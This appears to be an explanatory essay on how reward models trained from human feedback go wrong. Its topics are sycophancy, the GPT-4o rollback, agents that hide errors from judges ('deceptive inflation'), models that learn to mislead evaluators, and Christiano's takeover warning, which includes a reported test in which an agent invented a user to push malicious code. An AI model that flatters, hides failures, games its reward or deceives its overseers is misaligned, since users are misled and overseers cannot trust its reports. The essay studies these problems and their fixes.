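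This matters when results are uncertain. Suppose the bad, fair and good outcomes in the earlier example are worth 0, 2 and 10. A gamble with a 30 percent chance of the good outcome and a 70 percent chance of the bad one is worth 3 on average, which is better than a certain fair outcome. If judges compare each pair equally often and a quarter of their answers are reversed, the fitted rewards are about 0, 0.57 and 1.40. The gamble then appears to be worth 0.42, less than the fair outcome's 0.57, so an agent using these rewards would wrongly choose the fair outcome.

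People can also give inconsistent answers without making a mistake. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often have no preference to report and produce an answer because someone asked. In one dataset, a person rated a chatbot's standard greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another, a person rated the harmfulness of two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and gave one 100 and the other 0. About one in six pairs of ratings for prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points.

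Errors like these may not cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. But I am wary of concluding that the consistent raters were right.

Someone who rates every prompt 100 never contradicts themselves, so a measure of consistency can favour harsh judges. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves the reward model.

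### Longer, more confident, more agreeable

Bias is harder to detect than random error because judges with the same bias agree with each other. Wen, Zhong and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers that were long or assertive. They also describe a language model that exploited a reward model built from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange by writing long, lower-quality answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends controlling for length when comparing answers and checking the facts in confident ones, but gives no measurements of how well this works.

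People also reward agreement. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it endorses what the user believes even when the user is wrong. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found that, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested whether reward models have the same bias. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models.

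The reward models usually scored corrections higher than agreeing answers, but on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, agreeing answers earned more on average. When Shapira and colleagues generated more answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more frequent on these prompts and less frequent on the others.

A small bias among judges can become a large one in the trained model. Suppose 60 percent of judges prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry reward gap between the two answers is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A language model that initially gives each answer half the time is then trained with the penalised objective from the section on human feedback, where a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model. After training, it agrees 60 percent of the time with β = 1, 88 percent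 with β = 5, and 98 percent with β = 10.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, when the Bradley–Terry formula fits the judges' choices, the direction of the effect under light optimisation depends on the average of these log-odds over all pairs of agreeing and correcting answers. A few strong preferences for correction can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if judges prefer the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5 percent of the time in the tenth, the average reward favours correction.

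*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because comparisons can't fully separate a better answer from a more agreeable one. This is true of more data from judges with the same bias, but it seems too pessimistic about judges who know the facts, and the reward models in Shapira and colleagues' tests favoured corrections on most prompts. Shapira and colleagues suspect that part of the bias arises when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in the question. If so, having someone else judge the answers would help, but they have not tested this.

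### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not quantify how much the ratings contributed.

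Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, as some were more worried about changes in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company sided with the users and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

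Like the new reward signal, the trial with users largely measured whether people liked the answers in the moment, so it shared the signal's bias and was unlikely to catch the problem. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

### Judges who see only the log

A careful, unbiased judge can still reward the wrong behaviour if she sees only part of what an agent did. Someone who uses a chatbot to search the web, for example, usually doesn't see the pages it read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what agents learn from such judges. In its main example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the judge sees.

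Suppose a working installation is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user finds out later. Skipping the installation is worth 0. A skipped installation and a hidden failure both leave the log empty, so a judge who sees an empty log has to guess which one happened. A trusting judge puts the chance of a hidden failure at 25 percent, so she values an empty log at 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5. A suspicious judge puts the chance at 90 percent, so he values it at −5.4.

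The table shows the trusting judge with an installation that works half the time, and the suspicious judge with one that works 10 percent of the time:

| What the agent does | True value, 50% success | Value to trusting judge | True value, 10% success | Value to suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −5.4 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
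| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.25 | −4.8 | −4.3 |

The trusting judge teaches the agent to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. The agent need not intend to deceive, since it hides errors because that earns the most reward. The suspicious judge teaches it to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because an empty log would look even worse. They call this *overjustification*, where the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the judge sees, an agent that is optimal according to the judge but not for the user must do at least one of the two.

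Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the judge's answers follow from what she believes. A developer could try to model those beliefs. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Even a perfect model of the judge can leave the reward ambiguous. For example, a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so a developer can infer only an average value for the two kinds of success from her feedback. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with the messages switched off fits that feedback just as well, and an agent trained on it would switch them off.

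### Wrong answers that persuade people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a model on approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program. Two reward models provided the reward for the first task, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The model earned a reward for each program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

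Thirty-five people then judged the arguments, with three minutes and the passage for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was correct. The judges made more mistakes afterwards, and in particular accepted more wrong outputs:

| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
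|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Each question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than guessing. The trained model invented more convincing evidence than the original model and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, so judges relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so laziness does not explain their errors.

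The experiment had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 87 percent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the passages, so they could not assess whether an answer was correct. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and training could improve little besides how persuasive it sounded.

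Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They didn't repeat the task-specific version or the study with human judges. The programming task had milder faults, such as cutting off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original results are therefore good evidence that a model trained on an uninformed reward can mislead people, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect, or one as large.

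### Averaging people who disagree

Now suppose that the judges see everything and make only the errors described by the Bradley–Terry formula, but want different things. Sixty percent of them prefer answer A to answer B by a reward gap of 3, and the other 40 percent prefer B by the same amount. Each judge chooses their preferred answer 95 percent of the time, so A wins 59 percent of all comparisons. A reward model that gives each answer a single number will put the gap at 0.37, a mild preference that neither group holds. If the groups were the same size, the gap would be zero, as if every judge were indifferent.

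If the model starts out giving both answers equally often and β = 10, optimisation turns this mild preference into a policy of giving answer A about 97 percent of the time, including to the people who strongly prefer B. Collecting more anonymous comparisons can't correct this, because a single group with a weak preference for A would produce the same 59 to 41 split. We would need to know which comparisons came from the same person.

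A *distributional* reward model keeps the spread of opinion by predicting several possible scores for each answer and how likely each one is. For A it might predict a 60 percent chance of 1.5 and a 40 percent chance of −1.5, which average 0.3. Suppose a third answer, C, scores 0.2 with everyone. A system that maximises the average chooses A, while one that protects the worst-off group chooses C. A system could also work out which group a user belongs to and answer accordingly. A developer who keeps the spread can see this choice but still has to make it.

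Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for this kind of disagreement in Malaysia. The year of the country's independence, for example, could defensibly be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Twenty participants marked chatbot answers to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three answers and three raters. On 79 percent of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so a system that kept only the most popular one would discard another that most raters accepted.

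That figure is less informative than it looks, because the participants accepted 65 percent of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, we would expect two or more answers to win a majority on about 80 percent of prompts. Their written reasons are better evidence that the disagreement was meaningful. A reward model also doesn't have to discard the runner-up, since it can score it nearly as high as the winner.

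Ghafouri and colleagues warn that some apparent disagreement comes from badly worded questions. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A distributional reward model would record this as a difference in values, although clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

### What seems to help

Developers could see how large each judge's random error is by repeating a few questions, but they rarely do. Screening judges in advance looks less promising, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that judges' personal characteristics explained almost none of the differences in their consistency.

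Expertise does not ensure correct verdicts when judges lack time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues chose experienced readers and programmers as judges and paid them more for correct verdicts, but many still accepted wrong outputs. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had supplied the correct answers to the questions about passages. The study did not compare judges of different ability, so it doesn't show how much expertise helps.

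Another approach is to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that write a critique before choosing between two answers. A judge can guess the right choice half the time, so rewarding it for the choice alone also rewards bad reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26 percent of the cases where its choice was right, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34 percent. Wang and colleagues therefore gave AI judges an extra reward when the choice was right and the critique made the same main points as a person's. Two small models trained this way outperformed versions trained on choices alone. But because the method trains judges to match people's critiques, it can't correct a bias that those people share.

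Written principles can state that a model should not flatter, whereas comparisons leave each judge to decide whether to penalize flattery. However, OpenAI's published rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, and the rule had little effect because no required test checked whether the model followed it.

Automatic checks have the strongest evidence where they are possible. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. The check has to be thorough, because the misleading programs came from training with an automatic reward for passing the two easiest tests. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. They haven't tested it in training, and it depends on a detector that can recognise when a model is endorsing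 a false belief. A heavily optimised model might learn to avoid detection by agreeing more subtly. AI critics can also help judges find errors, within the limits described in the last section.

### Christiano's warning and a more hopeful reading

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he put at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, shared a concern that training gives models an incentive to get a high score, which is different from teaching them to help people. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also said systems can detect when someone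 is testing them and adjust to what they predict the evaluator wants.

The GPT-4o update is a clear example of a model earning approval without being more helpful. But a model that flatters its users is not necessarily trying to gain power over them, so predicting a takeover requires a further argument. Christiano's example of more dangerous behaviour was a safety test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code and invented a second user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

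Chandna and colleagues interpret the evidence on misleading answers more hopefully. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and consider the risk plausible for future models. But they doubt that a model will learn to mislead when it can get much more reward by being right, as it could in their corrected experiment. They blame the cases seen in real products on feedback from ordinary users, which they distinguish from that of paid annotators. Their reward model could read the whole passage before scoring an answer about it, whereas Christiano is concerned with systems whose work may be too difficult for any human judge to check.
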